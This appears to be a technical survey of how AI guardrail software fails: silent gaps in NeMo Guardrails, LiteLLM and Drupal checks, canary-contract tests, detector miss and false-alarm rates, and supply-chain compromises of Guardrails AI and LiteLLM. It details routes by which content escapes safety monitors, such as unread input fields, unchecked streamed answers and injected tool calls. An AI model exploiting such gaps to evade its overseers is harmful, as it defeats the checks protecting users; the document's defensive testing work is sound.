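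A guardrail might read the user's text from a field called "messages" while the framework also accepts text in a field called "input". If a request uses "input", the model answers normally, but the guardrail receives empty or outdated text. Images and live streams can also cause surface failures if the framework adds them to the request after the guardrail inspects it. The marker for this test goes only in the new field, image or stream.

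One project can have several kinds of failure. LiteLLM's four cases, which are separate from its security vulnerabilities, involve how it builds a guardrail's input, tool calls in streamed answers, policy updates held in memory, and hooks for requests that it passes straight through. Fixing one would not have fixed the others.

### A similar fault in Drupal

A very similar fault turned up in PHP software, which Liao's study doesn't cover. Drupal, a widely used system for running websites, has an AI module with its own regex guardrail. In *RegexpGuardrail::processOutput() unconditionally returns a PassResult without ever running the configured regex pattern*, the contributor ajv009 (2026) reported that the function for checking the model's answers returned a pass every time.

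A ready-made configuration for protecting personal data made this more serious. It applied four guardrails, for email addresses, phone numbers, credit cards and bank account numbers, to both the user's messages and the model's answers, and was presented as protecting both. The checks on messages worked, but those on answers did nothing. Whoever wrote the function knew about this limit, since a comment in the code stated that the guardrail processed only input, but the configuration still relied on it to check output. A reviewer who looked at only the function or only the configuration could have approved it without noticing a mistake.

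In *Issue #3580690 by ajv009*, the same contributor proposed a repair with tests for matching text, clean text and credit card numbers. The repaired check examines complete answers but still passes streamed ones unchecked, because their full text is not yet available. A site that streams all its answers would therefore get no output protection from it.

### A canary contract in pseudocode

The pseudocode below tests the NeMo regex fault. It uses a fake model that always gives the same answer, so the result does not depend on chance.

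```
canary  = "CANARY-7391"
pattern = "CANARY-[0-9]+"      # forbidden in the model's answers

function run(version, answer):
    guardrail = load(version, forbid_in_answers = pattern)
    model     = fake_model(always_answers = answer)
    result    = guardrail.ask("Any harmless question", model)
    return (detector_matched(result), answer_blocked(result))

# The old version sees the marker but lets it through
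assert run(before_repair, "Your code is " + canary) == (true, false)

# The repaired version sees the marker and blocks it
assert run(after_repair, "Your code is " + canary) == (true, true)

# A harmless answer still gets through
assert run(after_repair, "Your code is ready") == (false, false)
```

The marker appears only in the model's answer, so the check on the user's question cannot catch it by accident. Each run returns the visibility result, then the decision. The first two assertions confirm that the fault existed and the repair fixed it. Liao's definition does not require the third assertion, but without it a library that blocked every answer could count as repaired.

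A project's everyday CI runs need only the assertions about the current version. These tests can be quick and use few resources. Since version 0.22.0, NeMo Guardrails has included a fake model and other tools for testing a configuration without calling a real model, according to NVIDIA.

Each contract covers only one route, so a regex check that applies to questions, answers and retrieved documents needs at least three contracts, and a fourth if the application streams its answers. In Drupal, a test of the input check would have passed even though the output check did nothing.

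The test also depends on a marker that the detector is certain to recognise. This is easy to guarantee with a regex, but a trained detector would have to be replaced with a stand-in that always reports a violation.

### What ordinary tests missed

Liao compared full canary contracts with weaker checks in five cases: the Invariant and NeMo faults, one in CrewAI (a framework for teams of agents), one in Haystack (a framework for building AI applications), and one in LangChain's code for redacting streamed answers. Ordinary functional checks passed in all five. Checking only whether the monitor saw the marker missed the NeMo and Haystack faults, because both failures happened after the monitor had seen it.

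This result is less striking than it sounds because Liao included only faults that left the application running, so a check that the application runs was almost bound to pass. Five selected cases also can't show how good the projects' own test suites were. An ordinary test that a forbidden answer must be blocked would have caught the regex fault, and a maintainer could have written one without knowing about canary contracts.

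The comparison is still useful because the NeMo and Haystack faults are guardrail examples of the inadequate test oracles that Jiang and colleagues found in Hugging Face Transformers.

### How common these failures are

The 18 cases cannot be used to estimate a failure rate, because Liao gathered candidates from developers' discussions, searches of code changes and inspections of particular projects. One search for terms related to monitors and failures found 195 promising pull requests (proposed changes) and issues, but only nine led to new cases.

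Two other samples give a rough idea of the frequency. Liao found no qualifying repair among 55 randomly chosen merged pull requests, but the true share could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence.

For the second sample, Liao fixed the rules in advance and searched 300 recently closed pull requests, 186 of which had been merged. The search terms matched 27 candidates. Liao excluded 23, confirmed one and was still trying to reproduce three. One in 186 merged changes is about 0.5%, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 3%. If the other three also qualified, the share would be about 2%.

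At 0.5%, a project that merged 50 changes a month would repair about three such faults a year. This estimate could easily be too low, because a search for particular words misses repairs that developers described differently. More importantly, both samples count only repairs, so they leave out silent faults that nobody has noticed. The samples also don't show how many users a fault affected. A single fault could expose most of an application's traffic if it is on a busy route, or do no harm if nobody uses that route.

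### Comparison with other bugs in AI agents

*When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) analysed a much broader sample of 1,268 posts and pieces of code about bugs in agents, collected from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the Hugging Face forums. It excluded GitHub repositories run by the frameworks' own developers, so the bugs it covers are mostly ones that people met while building on a framework, whereas Liao studied faults inside the frameworks and safety tools.

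The agent core, roughly the part that coordinates the model with everything else, accounted for 57.1% of the Stack Overflow bugs. The tools that agents call came second. On GitHub, the responsible component was often hard to identify, but the agent core was again the most common among those that Islam and colleagues could identify. The agent core is too broad a category to show whether most bugs come from glue code, the code that joins one component to another.

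Their classification by type gives a better indication, although it has no category for glue code either.

| Type of bug | Stack Overflow | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 22.6% | 30.2% |
| API or library, such as conflicting versions | 18.8% | 16.7% |
| Configuration | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| Wrong arguments in a call | 11.2% | 6.0% |
| Wrong or missing module | 5.4% | 6.0% |
| Parsing the model's output | 3.6% | 0.5% |
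| All other types | 20.2% | 23.7% |

If glue code means library problems, wrong arguments, wrong modules and parsing, it accounts for 39% of the bugs on Stack Overflow and 29% on GitHub. Adding configuration raises the figures to 57% and 46%. Glue code is a large source of bugs under either definition, but it accounts for a majority only on Stack Overflow with configuration included. The "logic" category probably includes some glue code bugs too. The missing mapping in NeMo Guardrails would fit there, since the category covers missing code.

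Silent failures, in which an agent fails at a task without recording the failure, made up 1.6% of the bugs on Stack Overflow and 5.6% on GitHub, while crashes made up 60.6% and 47%. Silent failures may be undercounted because people don't ask for help with a failure they haven't noticed, whereas a crash gives them an error message to post. The effect was also unknown for 27% of the GitHub bugs. Liao's study has the opposite bias because it excluded crashes, so even together the two studies don't establish the true proportion of silent faults in guardrails.

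### Whether guardrails decay

Liao's 18 cases do not show that guardrails decay as the software around them changes. Showing that would require testing a version in which the guardrail worked, a later one in which it failed, and then the repaired version. Liao tested only the last two, and a guardrail that had never worked before the repair would produce the same result. Liao acknowledges that none of the cases establishes the full sequence.

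The NeMo regex check may well have been broken from the start. It was new in version 0.21.0, so it had no long history of protecting anyone. That version's release notes do not list the missing mapping among the bugs fixed, so it is unclear whether the maintainers repaired it before or after the release.

The eight gaps on new surfaces support the narrower claim that a guardrail's coverage can shrink as traffic moves to fields it does not read. Suppose all requests use the "messages" field, which the guardrail reads. A year later, 30% of requests use the newer "input" field, which it does not read. The share of harmful content that reaches the detector has fallen by 30%, although nobody has broken anything. Deployers could reasonably call this decay, but only if they knew how their own traffic had moved, and Liao's study has no traffic figures.

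NVIDIA's release notes suggest one way a working check could stop working. Before version 0.24.0, the library counted a reply it couldn't parse as a successful check, and version 0.24.1 added support for reading replies from Nemotron 3.5. A deployer who switched to a new safety model but kept an older version of the library could have lost the check without seeing an error. This is an inference from the two fixes, and NVIDIA does not describe it happening to anyone.

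The software around guardrails changes fast enough to make such faults likely. Islam and colleagues note that LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data, released more than 140 versions in 2024. Among bugs in agents built with LangChain, the share caused by the limits or misuse of a library's interface rose from about 25% in 2023 to 30% in 2025. But that share could have risen because other bugs became less common, and the increase doesn't show that any safety check stopped working.

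Researchers could find out whether an individual guardrail decayed or never worked by running the same canary on older versions. It decayed if a version from before the fault blocked the marker, and it never worked if every version back to the introduction of the check failed. A binary search through 1,000 commits would need about ten runs, provided the check went from working to broken only once. This method could also date a fault caused by missing code, which git blame cannot do reliably. The nine cases in established boundaries would be a good place to start because their tests already exist, though some tests would need changes to run on older code.

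If most of these faults came with the original feature, testing the whole route before the first release would catch them. If most appeared later, maintainers would need to repeat the tests whenever a model, framework or dependency changed.

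## Tests of how well open guardrails detect

A canary contract doesn't show how many real harmful messages a detector misses. The deployer should improve detection first if the detector misses a large share of these messages, or flags so many harmless ones that the deployer switches it off.

Recall is the share of harmful messages that a detector flags, and the miss rate is the share it lets through. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags. The base rate is the share of all messages that are harmful, which depends on the traffic, not the detector. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, and it depends on recall, the false-positive rate and the base rate.

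### What a weak detector costs

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, ran four open guard models on the same 1,200 or so English items, about half of them harmful.

| Guard model | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50.2% | 3.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34.5% | 4.8% |
| Aegis 7B | 16.7% | 18.7% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 13.1% |

Suppose a deployer uses ShieldGemma, and a fault loses a fifth of the verdicts. If the application calls the guardrail for 95% of messages and 98% of those reach the detector, the guardrail stops 37% of harmful messages. Repairing the fault would raise this to 46%, while switching to WildGuard without repairing it would raise it to 66%.

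These figures probably overstate WildGuard's advantage. Its training data overlapped with one of the benchmarks, and ShieldGemma covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses were content Google never meant it to catch. WildGuard also flagged more than three times as many harmless items as ShieldGemma, and on real traffic these false alarms can matter more than the misses.

### How false alarms swamp true ones

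Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its detector has 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate.

true alarms = 100 × 0.90 = 90

false alarms = 99,900 × 0.02 = 1,998

Only 4.3% of the alarms are correct. Perfect recall would raise that to 4.8%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. If the library blocks every flagged message, it rejects nearly 2,000 legitimate requests a day. If it sends those messages to staff instead, the staff read 22 false alarms for each real one. An executive quoted by Help Net Security about OpenGuardrails warned that alert fatigue can quickly become a problem for overworked administrators.

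This effect doesn't show in benchmark results because so many of the examples are harmful. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports 90.5% recall, a 4.3% false-positive rate and 91.8% precision for its small input guard. Those figures imply that roughly a third of the test examples were harmful. If one message in 1,000 were harmful, the guard's precision would be about 2%.

*OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-harm detector with 96% precision on its test set. When IBM used it to screen text that people had submitted to InstructLab, an open project for fine-tuning language models, precision fell to between 30% and 38%. It fell because hardly any of the submissions concerned self-harm, even though the false-positive rate improved from 2% to about 0.3% or less. The detector caught every real case, but the percentages are consistent with as few as three cases in one type of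 text, so this is weak evidence of high recall.

False alarms also add up when an agent takes many steps. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tests prompt-injection detectors on the output of agents' tools and also counts the share of tasks with at least one flagged output. If harmless tasks each involve 20 outputs and the errors are independent, a 2% false-positive rate per output would interrupt 33% of them.

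To choose between guards, a deployer has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Hu uses this formula, in which π is the base rate and λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm:

cost = (1 − π) × false-positive rate + π × λ × miss rate

When one message in 1,000 is harmful, WildGuard's errors do less harm overall than ShieldGemma's only if a miss is at least 237 times as bad as a false alarm. A mental-health service for young people could easily consider a miss that much worse, but a complaints desk probably wouldn't.

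### Recent results for open guards

Most published scores come from developers promoting their own guards, so it is useful when rivals get similar results for the same model. Hu measured 66% recall for Llama Guard 3. *RealGuard* (2026) reports 63% on users' requests and 54% on models' answers, and *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports 57% on its clean test set. A deployer who upgraded to the newer, larger Llama Guard 4 could have gained almost nothing, since its recall in *RealGuard* was 64% on requests and 53% on answers.

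Some other guards do much better. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* compares fifteen guards. Qwen3Guard 4B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, missed 9% of the harmful items in the clean set and flagged 4% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard 3, which is twice as large, missed 43% and flagged 2%.

IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 flagged 54.9% of 532 examples labeled harmless in the BeaverTails collection, according to *Semalith v1.4* (2026), which presents a competing guard. The competing guard flagged 47.4% of them, so the labels may be part of the problem. BeaverTails labels a question and its answer together, so a harmful question with a safe answer counts as harmless, and a guard that flags the question appears wrong.

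Agents read emails, tables and other material that looks different from chat. In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai tested ten prompt-injection detectors on 11,250 emails and 22,550 tables containing injected instructions, and on 11,248 harmless prompts. The table shows four of the detectors, with false-positive rates calculated from the published precision and recall.

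| Detector | Recall on emails | Recall on tables | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepset | 100% | 100% | about 56% |
| PIGuard | 96% | 94% | about 26% |
| Sentinel | 82% | 2% | about 7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 58% | 4% | about 25% |

Mozilla.ai recommends PIGuard as permissive enough to let harmless prompts through, but PIGuard flagged a quarter of them in the test. The harmless examples were chat prompts, so the test doesn't show how often PIGuard would flag an ordinary email. The fall in Sentinel's recall from 82% to 2% is more informative, because it shows that a good score on one format may not predict the score on another.

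Wang and Li (2025), who developed OpenGuardrails, report that their model had the best average results among the guards they compared. They use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. Their model scored 87.1 on English prompts, against 85.1 for the next best, and 88.5 on English answers, against 80.5. The lead on answers shrinks from eight points to about two without one benchmark, SafeRLHF, where their model scored 95.4 and no other guard exceeded 70.5. Wang and Li also released a training collection made from translations of five data sets, all of which appear in their tests in some form. If their model learned from similar material, the scores overstate how well it would do on new text.

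Good results on general benchmarks also don't carry over to rules a guard has never seen. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, wrote test questions from AI regulations and policy documents in 13 language settings. The largest Qwen3Guard model caught 44% of the plain violations and 4% of those set in a more realistic local context. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard caught 94% and 72%, but the researchers gave it the relevant rule with each question. Qwen3Guard has fixed categories, so its low scores partly reflect a mismatch between those categories and the tested rules. For a deployer with unusual rules, a guard that accepts custom rules may be more useful than one with a higher benchmark score, although gpt-oss-safeguard also flagged 27% of the plain harmless questions.

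### Ordinary documents change the verdict

Many applications retrieve documents and add them to the user's question for the model to consult. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the added documents change a guard's verdict. The researchers added five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful questions and compared the verdicts with and without the passages. The guards were three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss models, which the researchers prompted to act as guards.

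The passages changed the verdict on an average of 10.9% of questions, ranging from 3% to 24% across the five models. When the guards checked answers instead, 8.4% of verdicts changed, ranging from 5% to 15%. On questions, 72% of the changes replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one, as did 64% of the 150 changes on answers that the researchers labelled by hand.

Llama Guard 4 was the least stable when judging questions, changing 24% of its verdicts. Of those changes, 90% were errors, so its miss rate rose by about 19 percentage points. Adding even one passage to the context had a clear effect, and adding more made little further difference for most models. Asking the gpt-oss models to reason harder, or telling guards to take the context into account, helped only slightly.

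A library can avoid much of this by sending the user's question to the detector on its own and checking the retrieved documents separately, which NeMo Guardrails supports. Recall therefore depends on how the library assembles the detector's input. Deployers who rely on a benchmark of bare questions will overestimate recall if the library adds documents to the question before checking it.

### Better detection without a better model

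Maintainers can fix several other detection problems without training a new model. One is a threshold that no longer suits the model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied guards that read the internal activity of the language model they protect. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with an updated version. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and at least halved in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

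A common accuracy measure, the AUROC, would not have revealed this. It is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, and it changed by less than 0.006 in all 18 comparisons. The guards still ranked prompts about as well as before, but the scores had moved relative to the threshold. In the nine comparisons of the study's first phase, resetting the threshold with a stored set of harmless prompts brought the false-positive rate back to about 1%. Resetting it requires no new labels, but maintainers must protect the stored prompts from tampering.

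*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), which simulated changes in the numerical representations that a classifier reads, recommends mandatory retraining after every model update. Shire and Kim's results from real updates suggest that resetting the threshold is often enough, and it takes much less work. Guards that read only text, such as Llama Guard, don't depend on the protected model's internals. A new version of the guard itself could still shift its scores, so maintainers should record each threshold with the model version it belongs to.

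The name of a setting can mislead deployers. Wang and Li list thresholds of 0.3 as "low", 0.5 as "medium" and 0.7 as "high", and explain that a lower threshold catches more. If the software used these labels, a deployer who chose "high" expecting high sensitivity would get the least sensitive of the three settings.

Changing the threshold cannot fix a detector that gives harmless inputs very high attack scores. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that one detector gave 32.1% of the difficult harmless inputs an attack score of at least 0.9 out of 1. Those inputs scored like real attacks, so the detector needs better training.

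Code can work around a detector's limit on input length. Prompt Guard, a small detector from Meta, processes at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. If a library cuts off a longer document at that limit, the rest goes unchecked. The library can instead split the document into segments, score each one and keep the highest score, but this adds false alarms. If each segment of a harmless ten-segment document has an independent 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, the detector will flag about 10% of such documents.

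Prompt templates, the fixed instructions around the text to be judged, can also make a detector fail. When Mozilla.ai added worked examples to the template for GLIDER, a general-purpose judge model, GLIDER judged the examples and ignored the conversation. Hu tested four general-purpose models on three benchmarks and swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". In four of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the swap changed the model's most common error from false alarms to misses, or the reverse. Rewording the instruction had that effect in only one combination.

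Detection scores often vary more between languages than between guards. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports that WildGuard's F1 score on one set of prompts was 88.8 in English and 52.8 in Arabic. On a different set, Wang and Li report 93.9 and 17.3. Qwen3Guard 4B, in strict mode, scored 89.3 in English and 85.5 in Arabic on the first set, so a deployer with Arabic-speaking users could get much better detection by choosing another guard. Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* tested guardrails for a humanitarian chatbot with policies in English and Farsi.

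A regression test on a fixed data set can catch many of these problems before a release. Hu published the list of test items and each model's verdicts, so maintainers can run a new version on the same items and see which verdicts changed. Hu's ranking of models was stable with about 100 items per benchmark, but detecting a small drop between two versions takes more items. Hu's items are all in English, so maintainers need a separate set for each other language they claim to support.

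### Whether frozen detectors get worse

Some direct evidence supports the claim that an unchanged detector becomes less accurate as attacks change. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a jailbreak detector on one month of data from 2023 and ran it unchanged on data from the next nine months. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the frozen detector caught 95.8% of the jailbreaks, while a version retrained every week caught 99.7%. Retraining worked just as well when the detector labelled the new data itself, if people had labelled the whole first month. With only one week of human labels, self-labelling did noticeably worse because the detector was training on more of its own labelling errors.

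The study is probably right that detection declines over time, but the rate it measured may not apply to guards in use today. Piet and colleagues drew about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks from 76 prompts on a jailbreak-sharing website and used the site's votes to estimate which were popular each day, so these were not messages that users had sent on those days. A detector trained on a single month of data may also decline faster than one trained on a larger and more varied collection. But attackers may change their methods faster now than in 2023.

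Other papers repeat the claim but add no measurements over time. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) states that a deployed classifier's verdicts get worse as traffic shifts, citing Piet and colleagues. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) keeps the thresholds of three released detectors fixed while changing the type of attack. This test can show how the detectors handle unfamiliar attacks, but not how soon such attacks become common in real traffic.

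When harmful messages are rare, measuring the decline in detection on live traffic takes a lot of labelling. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, a deployer would have to label about 200,000 random messages to find 200 harmful ones. Labelling only the messages the detector flagged would take far less work, but it would leave out every harmful message the detector missed. A rise in false positives is much easier to notice, since almost any sample of traffic contains plenty of harmless messages.

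## Incident reports: when guardrail software is itself the security hole

A detector that misses attacks leaves a deployer about as exposed as having no guardrail, but a security hole in the guardrail software can leave the deployer more exposed. An intruder who takes control of the software gets access that ordinary users of the application never have. In 2026 attackers published malicious versions of Guardrails AI and LiteLLM, and researchers disclosed several serious flaws in LiteLLM's code.

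### What an attacker gains from a guardrail

A guardrail has to read messages to check them, so an attacker who controls it can read every prompt and answer. A library such as Guardrails AI also runs inside the application with the application's permissions, so it can read the same files and settings. These often include database passwords and API keys, the secret strings that let a program use a paid service such as a language model.

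The LiteLLM gateway can hold the keys for every model provider a company uses, according to *Off Guard*, a report from the cloud security company Wiz (Shriki, 2026). Wiz finds LiteLLM in about a third of the cloud environments it sees. A takeover of LiteLLM also exposes the secrets that decrypt its stored credentials (The Hacker News, 2026).

An intruder can also change what passes through the gateway. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* shows that a compromised gateway can insert tool calls into a model's responses, so that an agent such as Claude Code carries out the attacker's commands. A guardrail running in that gateway offers no defence, since the attacker controls it too.

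### The malicious Guardrails AI release

At about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May 2026, an attacker published version 0.10.1 of Guardrails AI on PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers install packages. The security company Gurucul compared it with version 0.10.0 and found about 15 extra lines in a single file (*Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package*). When a program on Linux loaded the package, those lines downloaded a second program and ran it, even if the application had not checked any messages.

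The release was part of a larger campaign. OSV's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai (PyPI)* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source security problems, attributes it to a group called TeamPCP, whose "Mini Shai-Hulud" worm stole credentials and used them to infect every package the victim could publish. The group released over 400 malicious versions of 172 packages within five hours that day, according to Hackread's *TeamPCP Used Mini Shai-Hulud Worm to Poison Over 400 npm and PyPI*.

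According to Gurucul's summary of the project's SECURITY_ADVISORY.md file, someone had stolen an employee's GitHub access token, a secret that lets a program act as that employee. The attacker used it to trigger CI workflows in several of the company's repositories, which exposed the secrets for publishing releases, and then published 0.10.1 with them. The attacker apparently didn't need a flaw in the guardrail's code or a reviewer's approval.

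Outside researchers spotted the malicious version within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the project, which stopped new installations. The maintainers told users to return to 0.10.0 and replace any credentials that an affected machine could reach. They also said they would invalidate all API keys for their own hosted services on 13 May, according to OSV's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026), which reproduces their advisory. A clean version, 0.10.2, followed.

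Warnings reached deployers at very different speeds. OSV's record of the malicious package is dated less than five hours after the upload. The CVE entry, CVE-2026-45758, rated 9.6 out of 10 for severity, did not appear until 5 June, according to MITRE's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026). A scanner that relied only on CVE entries would have missed the package for more than three weeks. The date in the advisory could also mislead people. The warning covers anyone who installed the package on 11 May, but 6 p.m. Pacific time that day was already 1 a.m. on 12 May in UTC, the time zone that many server logs use.

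The maintainers reported that their servers had received no requests from version 0.10.1 and that their logs contained no evidence of user data leaving through their systems. The lack of requests is mild evidence that few people used the release, because the rest of the package was unchanged and would presumably have contacted those servers as usual. But the logs do not show what happened on users' machines, because the malware contacted the attacker's servers. The attacker could also replace the second program at any time, so even a saved copy of the package does not show what each victim ran.

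Harvey's figure of 250,000 downloads a month implies roughly 700 in two hours, though some of those would have been of older versions. Many would have come from automated builds, but these can hold valuable secrets too.

### Two compromised LiteLLM releases

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that on 24 March 2026 someone uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process. Both versions contained code to collect cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and they stayed available for about 40 minutes. The maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner they ran in their CI, which attackers had compromised earlier.

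The March attack did not affect users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the program with everything it needs to run. The maintainers had specified the exact version of each dependency in the image, so it never included the malicious packages.

LiteLLM responded by pausing releases, replacing its maintainers' credentials and hiring Google's Mandiant team to investigate. Its staff and an outside firm, Veria Labs, checked the previous 20 versions and found no sign of tampering, according to LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates*. On 30 March LiteLLM published a clean version from a rebuilt pipeline with isolated environments and stricter checks. It also began signing its Docker images so that users could confirm where they came from. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for machine-learning developers, adds that LiteLLM moved its releases into a separate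 repository.

In October, an attacker used the rebuilt pipeline to publish malware. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the company's account of how this happened.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 May | A file in a public LiteLLM repository exposed the master key to an internal platform for coding agents. The team quickly hid the file and listed the key for cancellation, but never cancelled it. |
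| 10 October | An attacker used the key to enter the platform and took a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. |
| 10–21 October | The attacker added CI workflows to internal repositories to extract their secrets, and obtained the tokens of two engineers. |
| 21 October | The attacker pointed the release pipeline at a malicious repository and published version 1.107.0. |

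The new controls blocked the attacker's first attempt to alter the release repository, because very few people could approve changes to it. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn the controls off, a step more likely to attract attention. Such controls protect users only while the owner's credentials are safe, because the owner can disable them.

LiteLLM had also relaxed its rule for approving releases that week. Normally, an engineer starts a release and a special account, tied to a physical device in the office, approves it. To publish fixes more often, the company had temporarily let any two engineers start and approve a release, and the attacker had two engineers' tokens. Wang notes that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the normal approval rule anyway. That is convincing, so the relaxed rule probably made the attack easier to hide but did not make it possible.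 The more serious mistakes were leaving an exposed key active for 136 days and giving an experimental tool a token with full control of the company's code.

A small company can have good tests and careful reviewers and still have nobody awake when a malicious release appears. Version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC (4:40 a.m. in California). The team noticed shortly before 13:00, and PyPI froze the release at 13:23. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20, partly because the team had to wake the people with access to them. The March upload also came before dawn in California, and the Guardrails AI upload came in the early evening.

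Two measures that would have helped in March, using the official Docker image and checking the release's signature, failed in October. The Docker tags "latest" and "main-stable", which many deployers use to fetch the current version, pointed to malicious images. Checking the signature did not help either, because a valid signature confirms only that a release came from the project's pipeline, and *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the official pipeline had built and signed this one.

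The malware ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one unrelated to LiteLLM, and it collected the provider keys in the gateway's database. Installing a clean version over the old one is therefore not enough, and the Korean post advises users to delete the malicious files before reinstalling LiteLLM.

### Why CI is a route to every user

All three attacks involved CI because automatic publishing needs a credential that PyPI will accept. If a CI workflow can use that credential, an attacker who can run code in the workflow may be able to use or copy it. Code in the workflow can come from a scanner such as Trivy, a dependency of the tests, or anyone with permission to change a workflow file.

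A project can limit the damage by keeping the publishing credential away from the workflows that run tests and scanners. LiteLLM did this with a separate release repository, so the October attacker had to take control of the release process instead of copying the credential. But ordinary workflows could still read the company's other secrets.

These attacks show that the number of CI checks is a poor measure of security, since each added tool is another program that may be able to read the project's secrets. They are not a reason to publish by hand, because credentials can also be stolen from a maintainer's laptop, and a manual release leaves fewer records for investigators. Wang could reconstruct the October attack in two days largely because GitHub had recorded the changes.

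### Flaws in the code itself

Besides publishing malicious releases, attackers can exploit flaws in genuine ones. The table lists published flaws of this kind in Guardrails AI and LiteLLM.

| Software | Type of flaw | Versions | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails AI | Python code hidden in an XML file runs when a user loads the file | Fixed in 0.5.10 | Researchers first made contact in July 2024 and published in September |
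| Guardrails AI | Installing a validator runs a script that nobody has checked | Affects versions up to 0.6.7 | Listed in 2026 |
| LiteLLM | Missing permission check; separate flaw that exposes provider keys | Fixed in 1.83.9 | Public on 13 October 2026 |
| LiteLLM | Three flaws that together let an ordinary account run code on the server | Fixed in 1.83.14 | Fixed on 2 May 2026, public in June |
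| LiteLLM | Login bypass; code execution through custom guardrails | Patched | Wiz's full report came on 9 September 2026 |
| LiteLLM | Anyone can read files without logging in | Fixed in 1.103.10, 1.104.8, 1.105.6 and 1.106.5 | Public on 6 December 2026 |

Vendors can be slow to answer security reports, as the first Guardrails AI flaw shows. The security company HiddenLayer contacted several administrators on 8 July 2024, and a week later the vendor gave it an email address for the report. On 6 September, HiddenLayer was still trying to reach the vendor before the planned disclosure date, according to its *SAI Security Advisory* (2024). OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1432* lists 21 full releases with the flaw, from 0.2.9 to 0.5.9.

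GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Guardrails-Ai package* lists the second flaw, which is in the system for installing validators. It also has a malware entry for 19 May 2026, but the text is about JavaScript charting packages, so the entry is probably a filing error rather than evidence of a second compromise.

For LiteLLM, the public dates show how long a fix was available before the announcement, but not how long the maintainers took to write it. The most striking case is the set of flaws announced on 13 October, which Check Point researchers found and version 1.83.9 fixed (Palmer, 2026, *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*). Judging by the version numbers, that release came before 1.83.14, which appeared on 2 May. Deployers who updated routinely had therefore been protected from these flaws for more than five months, while those who waited for a public warning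 had run vulnerable code all that time.

Two of the flaws that Wiz found are especially relevant to how guardrails fail. One was in the login check for LiteLLM's connection to external tools, which accepted both LiteLLM's own tokens and tokens meant for other services. If a token failed LiteLLM's check, the code treated it as another service's token and let the user in, so any invented token worked. The code allowed unknown cases by default, as NeMo Guardrails once did with results it could not interpret. Wiz saw attackers using the flaw, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities.

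The other flaw was in the guardrail feature itself. LiteLLM lets administrators write custom guardrails in Python, and the server runs that code. An attacker with administrator access could use the feature to run any program with full control of the server. Removing the feature would hurt deployers who need custom checks, but a feature that runs code needs strict isolation and reliable access control.

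Many deployers had not even set up that check. Of 3,074 LiteLLM gateways that Wiz found on the public internet, 9.6% accepted the default master key or required no login. Deployers are partly to blame, but LiteLLM also treated every visitor as an administrator when nobody had configured a login, a default that the maintainers have since changed. The figure excludes gateways inside company networks, which may be better or worse configured.

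An executive at the security company Black Duck told Palmer that the October flaws were "familiar application security failures". Ordinary tests could catch many of them. One test can log in as a user with few rights, attempt each administrative action and check that the server refuses. Another can send a request with an invented token and check that the login check rejects it. Both resemble a canary contract because they test how the software handles a case it should reject.

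LiteLLM's long list of reported vulnerabilities doesn't prove that it is less secure than other guardrail software. It is very popular and holds valuable keys, and several research teams examined it in the same year, as happened with OpenSSL after Heartbleed. Wiz's team also used Claude Code to help search the code. A missing permission check is still a serious mistake, however it is found.

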